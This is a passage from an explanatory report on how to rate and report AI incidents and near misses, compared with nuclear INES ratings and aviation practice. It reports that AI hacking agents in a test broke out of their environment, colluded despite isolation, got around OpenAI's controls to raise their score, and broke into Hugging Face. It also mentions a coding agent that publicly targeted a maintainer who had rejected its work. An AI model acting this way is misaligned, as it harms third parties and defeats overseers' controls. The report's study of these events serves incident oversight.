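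A cost of $500,000 would lower the Delphi rating for financial loss to 2. The tracker's score would probably be similar, since the study adapted an earlier version of the tracker's scale. None of these ratings depends on how many agents were involved or how many safeguards they got past.

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state's reporting law also leaves unclear whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. One could argue that it was, because the agents' unauthorised contact was a deceptive way around OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The opposing argument is that the agents were acting to raise their score and not to deceive OpenAI, or that the break-in did not materially raise the risk of a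 catastrophe.

### The break-in as a near miss

If raters judged the break-in by its failed safeguards, as INES raters judge near misses, it would rate higher than on the harm-based scales. This rating is also only an illustration, because no official body has rated the break-in this way.

At least three safeguards failed. The test environment should have kept the agents away from other companies' systems, isolation should have stopped them from working together, and training should have made them unwilling to attack a real company. INES raters would next ask how often to expect such a challenge to the safeguards. Capable hacking agents will probably often try something their testers did not intend, so this challenge belongs in the "expected" column of the INES grid.

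The answer depends on what the safeguards were meant to prevent. They did not protect Hugging Face, so in that respect the break-in was an accident, which INES would rate by the harm it did. But they may also have been meant to prevent something much worse, such as an attack on a hospital or a power grid. No such attack happened, so the protection was in some sense adequate, and the rating grid gives 2 or 3.

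There is a good case for a rating of 3. Hundreds of agents misbehaved together, so the problem was not limited to one agent. The harm also seems to have stayed small partly because of the agents' goals, which nobody had designed as a safeguard. The steel lining that held at Davis-Besse, a level 3 event, was not designed as a safeguard either.

A sceptic could reasonably choose 2 or lower. A nuclear plant has a safety analysis that lists possible accidents, their expected frequency and the safeguards against them. AI developers have no agreed list like this, so nobody can count how many more failures it would have taken for the break-in to become a catastrophe. If the agents had neither the ability nor any reason to attack a power grid, the break-in was far from becoming one.

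One of the AI Incident Database's classifications defines "critical" harm to include near misses, such as events in which many people "were almost killed" or in which national or global interests came close to serious disruption. A near miss can therefore get the same rating as a disaster, but raters still have to decide what "almost" means.

### Where the definitions are weakest

Gomez and colleagues built a set of rules that covers both harm and near misses. The rules use eight questions, including whether AI was a cause, whether the event belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm was and whether it crossed borders. The answers determine whether to escalate the incident to international coordination, send an alert or discard it. The researchers tested the rules on ten real or alleged incidents, of which five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither.

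Three kinds of event are escalated before anyone gets hurt: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control over a model. The idea comes from the International Health Regulations, under which even a single case of smallpox must be reported to WHO.

Even these rules leave room for disagreement about the Hugging Face break-in, which was not one of the ten test incidents. It could qualify for escalation as a loss of control, or for an alert as a near miss that revealed a weakness other companies might share. The closest test case was a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues classified that case as a loss of control but gave it only an alert.

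The rules worked best for separate, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-backed hacking campaign. The definitions were weakest for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. In one test case, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to create sexualised images of others without their consent, peaking at about 6,700 images an hour. Another case involved the roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

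Neither case reached level 4, the minimum for escalation by severity, in any category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine these scores, and its descriptions did not fit harms such as distress, dependence or loss of dignity. Gomez and colleagues still count both as escalated because they judged the pattern as a whole to be more severe than its parts. That judgement is sensible, but they acknowledge that other raters using the same written scale could decide differently. Ten incidents are too few to show how often this would happen.

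Psychological harm also has no clear beginning or end. If every case among users worldwide triggered an escalation, the alerts would never stop, but if none did, the problem would go unnoticed. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would measure how many users show signs of harm and report a sudden or sustained rise. Singapore's health ministry monitors influenza in a similar way.

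A shared severity rating would require developers to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic has studied conversations that could disempower people, so their figures are not comparable. Both figures also come from occasional research, so they can't show a sudden rise. If each company sets its own baseline, a company that starts with a high rate of harm could report nothing for years.

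### Getting near misses reported

Developers are usually the first to see that a safeguard has failed, and often the only ones, but they also have the least reason to tell anyone. Gomez and colleagues see this as an argument for mandatory reporting, but as of April 2026 they had found no binding AI rules that required reports of near misses in general.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has relied on news reports, which rarely cover failures that companies keep to themselves. Perset and colleagues describe plans to let people submit reports directly through a 29-question form, which they encourage national authorities to try. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines.

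Officials also have to decide who receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares systems run by regulators with those run by agencies that have no power to punish. It also compares mandatory reporting thresholds with voluntary channels. A regulator can demand information, but a company may tell it as little as the law allows. In aviation, international rules require investigations of near misses and keep those investigations separate from blame, so that people are willing to admit mistakes.

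That separation would be hard for an event like the Hugging Face break-in. The company that can best explain what went wrong is now being sued over it, and a frank report could become evidence. A reporting law could protect near-miss reports from use in court, but it would also have to prevent companies from escaping liability for real harm by reporting it first.
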